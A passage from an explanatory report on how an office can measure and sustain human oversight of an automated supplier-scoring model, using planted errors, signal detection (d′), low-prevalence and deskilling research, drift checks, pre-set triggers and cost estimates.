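The fake items are a useful measure, but they overstate how well the screeners perform, since the screeners found a larger share of them than of the real ones. Some of the fake pictures look artificial. The office should expect its own catch rate to overstate performance too, and use it mainly to follow changes over time.

The airport data also show how many tests it takes to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 fake items per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. That is enough for a rough comparison, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a result has consequences for the person. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last, because screeners who find nearly everything are hard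 to tell apart. If a test with reliability $r$ becomes $k$ times as long, its new reliability is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Each analyst in the invented office gets only 10 planted errors a year. If analysts differ as much as screeners do, $k$ is 0.1 and the reliability is about 0.19. With reliability that low, the office shouldn't rank or punish individual analysts on these results, but it can still use them to judge its review process as a whole.

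### Catches, false alarms and d′

Suppose the analysts catch 30 of the 50 planted errors (60%) and wrongly flag 35 of the 350 sound scores (10%). Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

$$d' = z(0.60) - z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 \approx 1.5$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. Every file arouses some suspicion in the analyst, and she flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong scores arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, and d′ is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she can't tell wrong scores from sound ones. With a d′ of 3, she would catch about 96% of errors at the same 10% false-alarm rate.

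The office can use d′ to tell whether analysts are better at recognising errors or are just flagging more scores. If the analysts flagged 30% of sound scores instead of 10%, they would catch 84% of the errors, but d′ would still be 1.5. The formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.9 for these numbers.

Real errors are rarer than planted ones. If 2% of the year's 400 real scores are wrong, the analysts catch about 5 of the 8 errors and raise about 39 false alarms on the other 392 scores. Only about one flag in nine is right, compared with 30 out of 65 in the test. The analysts are as good as they were in the test, but sound scores outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a manager who sees only the flags might wrongly conclude that the analysts are careless.

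The office should examine why analysts miss errors as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes whether a clue was available, whether the person noticed it and whether she interpreted it correctly. If the analyst's screen never showed the company number on the accounts, the office should change the display. If she saw the wrong number but didn't recognise it as a sign of an error, she needs training.

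### Rare errors and heavy workloads

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People also find a smaller share of the rarer kinds of target. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

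People may miss rare targets partly out of habit, because those who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to answer too fast. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention. All these tasks involve quick searches of pictures, so the effect may be quite different in size for an analyst who studies a file at length.

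Few remedies for missing rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in seven earlier experiments by Wolfe's team, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. When they added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or in one block, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

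Planted errors may therefore keep analysts alert as well as test them, so a catch rate of 60% while the office is planting errors doesn't show what the analysts would catch if it stopped. The office should plant errors all year, not for one week each spring, and keep varying the kinds of error. It also shouldn't expect planted errors to replace a second reader. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

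Workload also affects how much screeners detect. EU rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a stretch. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time over a four-month trial. Their hit rate fell with time only when they had many images to inspect per minute. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern, with the hit rate at more than 5.4 images a minute falling from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The screeners in the four-month trial could stop when tired, so the results might have been worse with a fixed hour.

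An analyst who handles 80 files a year is not under that pressure, unless she has to clear 60 of them in a week. The evidence applies more directly to a supervisor who watches a stream of automatic approvals.

### Whether skill fades

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI is still the 2025 study of 19 colonoscopy doctors, whose detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion* gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But differences between the patients, the change of season, or a trend that had already begun could also have caused the drop.

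A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before the period and 27.2% after it. The inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% and 36.3%, a change that was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

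The two studies don't contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial was also a weak test of skill loss in experienced doctors, because AI hadn't improved their detection and they may never have relied on it. Its results for them are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. It is therefore reasonable to worry about loss of skill, but the effect hasn't been established.

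Gan and Gan explain why a better automated checker could leave staff less able to catch errors when it fails. In their mathematical model, an organisation pays for practice only while it prevents enough errors to justify its cost, and a better checker leaves fewer errors to prevent. In one simulation, staff with a mediocre checker caught 86.8% of errors while it worked and 75.0% when it first failed. Staff with an excellent checker caught 99.3% while it worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed. These figures depend on assumed values, and the second group recovered most of the difference within ten periods.

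Retraining staff after a failure comes too late to help with their first decisions. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, staff must start about 37% above the level they need ($1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$). Some regulators therefore require regular practice. In the United States, airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. The office could use the 40 files on which it hides the score for such practice, and plant a few errors in them to measure unaided skill.

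The same measurements can help show whether analysts merely follow a tool. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of two sources of evidence add up when the sources are independent and people use both fully. Suppose the office's analysts have a d′ of 1.5, and it buys software with a d′ of 2 that warns of mismatched accounts. Together they should reach 2.5 ($\sqrt{1.5^2+2^2}$). If the analysts reach only 2 with the software, they add nothing to it. They may be deferring to it or relying on the same clues.

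### Drift in the model, the cases and the people

Drift is a change over time that makes an earlier test result out of date. The model drifts if the vendor refits it or a data supplier stops sending court filings. The cases drift if interest rates rise, or if the manufacturer starts buying from a country that the model knows little about. The analysts can drift too. The office can tell these apart by repeating three tests:

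| What has changed | Scoring 50 old files again | Checks of cleared suppliers | Noise audit with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Different scores | More problems, perhaps much later | No change |
| The suppliers | No change | More problems than the scores imply | No change on old files |
| The analysts | No change | No change | Different estimates or a different spread |

If 3 of the 50 old files cross the 1% line after an update, and those files are typical, the office will treat about 60 of its 1,000 suppliers differently each year. The old files can't reveal that court filings no longer arrive for new suppliers, because the stored copy still contains them. The random checks of cleared files therefore have to compare the model's data with the original sources. Gan and Gan recommend testing an automated checker on new cases from current work, because it can lose accuracy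 on unfamiliar cases without any visible fault.

### Triggers for changing the degree of automation

The office should decide what each result will lead to before it sees any results. Otherwise the people who depend on automatic approval will find reasons to wait another year. The triggers could be:

| Sign | Trigger | False alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 600 cleared suppliers | 6 or more in a year | 8% | Narrow: review every supplier above 0.33% |
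| Wrong data in 60 random checks | 4 or more files | 3% | Suspend automatic approval until someone fixes the data |
| Planted errors caught | 24 or fewer of 50 | 6% | Cut workloads, retrain and extend nothing |
| Old files that cross the 1% line | 3 or more of 50, with no announced update | Almost none for a fixed formula | Suspend until the vendor explains |

The false-alarm figures are the chances that each trigger fires in a year when nothing has got worse. They assume that normally 3 cleared suppliers fail and 2% of files contain wrong data, and that the true catch rate is still 60%. The second trigger would fire about 86% of the time if 10% of files contained wrong data, and the third about 90% of the time if the catch rate had fallen to 40%. At least one of the first three triggers will give a false alarm in about one year in six. The office can accept this because a month without automatic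 approval costs about €5,000 net.

The office needs more evidence to extend automation than to narrow it, because it learns less about suppliers once nobody reviews them. Before raising the line from 1% to 1.5%, it could require two years without a trigger, a failure rate in that band that matches the scores, and evidence that few reviews in the band prevented a loss.

The formula for the review threshold can mislead when reviews start catching fewer errors. If the catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, and the share of losses that reviews avert fell in proportion, from 40% to about 27%, the threshold would rise from 1% to 1.5%. The office would then automate more because its oversight had become worse. It should try to fix the reviews first, and raise the threshold only if that fails.

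### What the checking costs and what it catches

Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's automated customer-service agent, according to a McKinsey finding cited in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Its author, Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, argues that banks need evidence of where intervention catches material problems and where it only adds delay. His argument holds even though his employer sells software.

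Suppose each wrong score in the invented office hides a supplier that has a 20% chance of failing and that the office would otherwise refuse. Accepting such a supplier saves €6,000 but adds €10,000 in expected losses, so each missed error costs €4,000. Catching about 5 errors saves roughly €19,000, while following up all 44 flags at €100 each costs €4,400. The flags are therefore well worth pursuing, even though eight out of nine are false alarms. If the analysts became suspicious enough to catch 84% of the errors, the extra catches would save about €7,800 and the extra flags would cost about €8,000, so the office would gain nothing. The extra suspicion would be worth the expense for makers of brake parts, because their failures cost ten times as much.

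The choice of model also affects the cost of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 1,000 suppliers and €200 per review, that difference would come to €19,200 a year, so an office that compares models only on accuracy could easily choose the one that costs more to oversee.

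The 50 planted files cost up to €10,000 a year in analysts' time. If the catch rate fell to 40% and reviews therefore prevented a third less in losses from failures, the office would lose about €313,000 a year. The test would therefore pay for itself if it led the office to prevent one such year about every thirty years.
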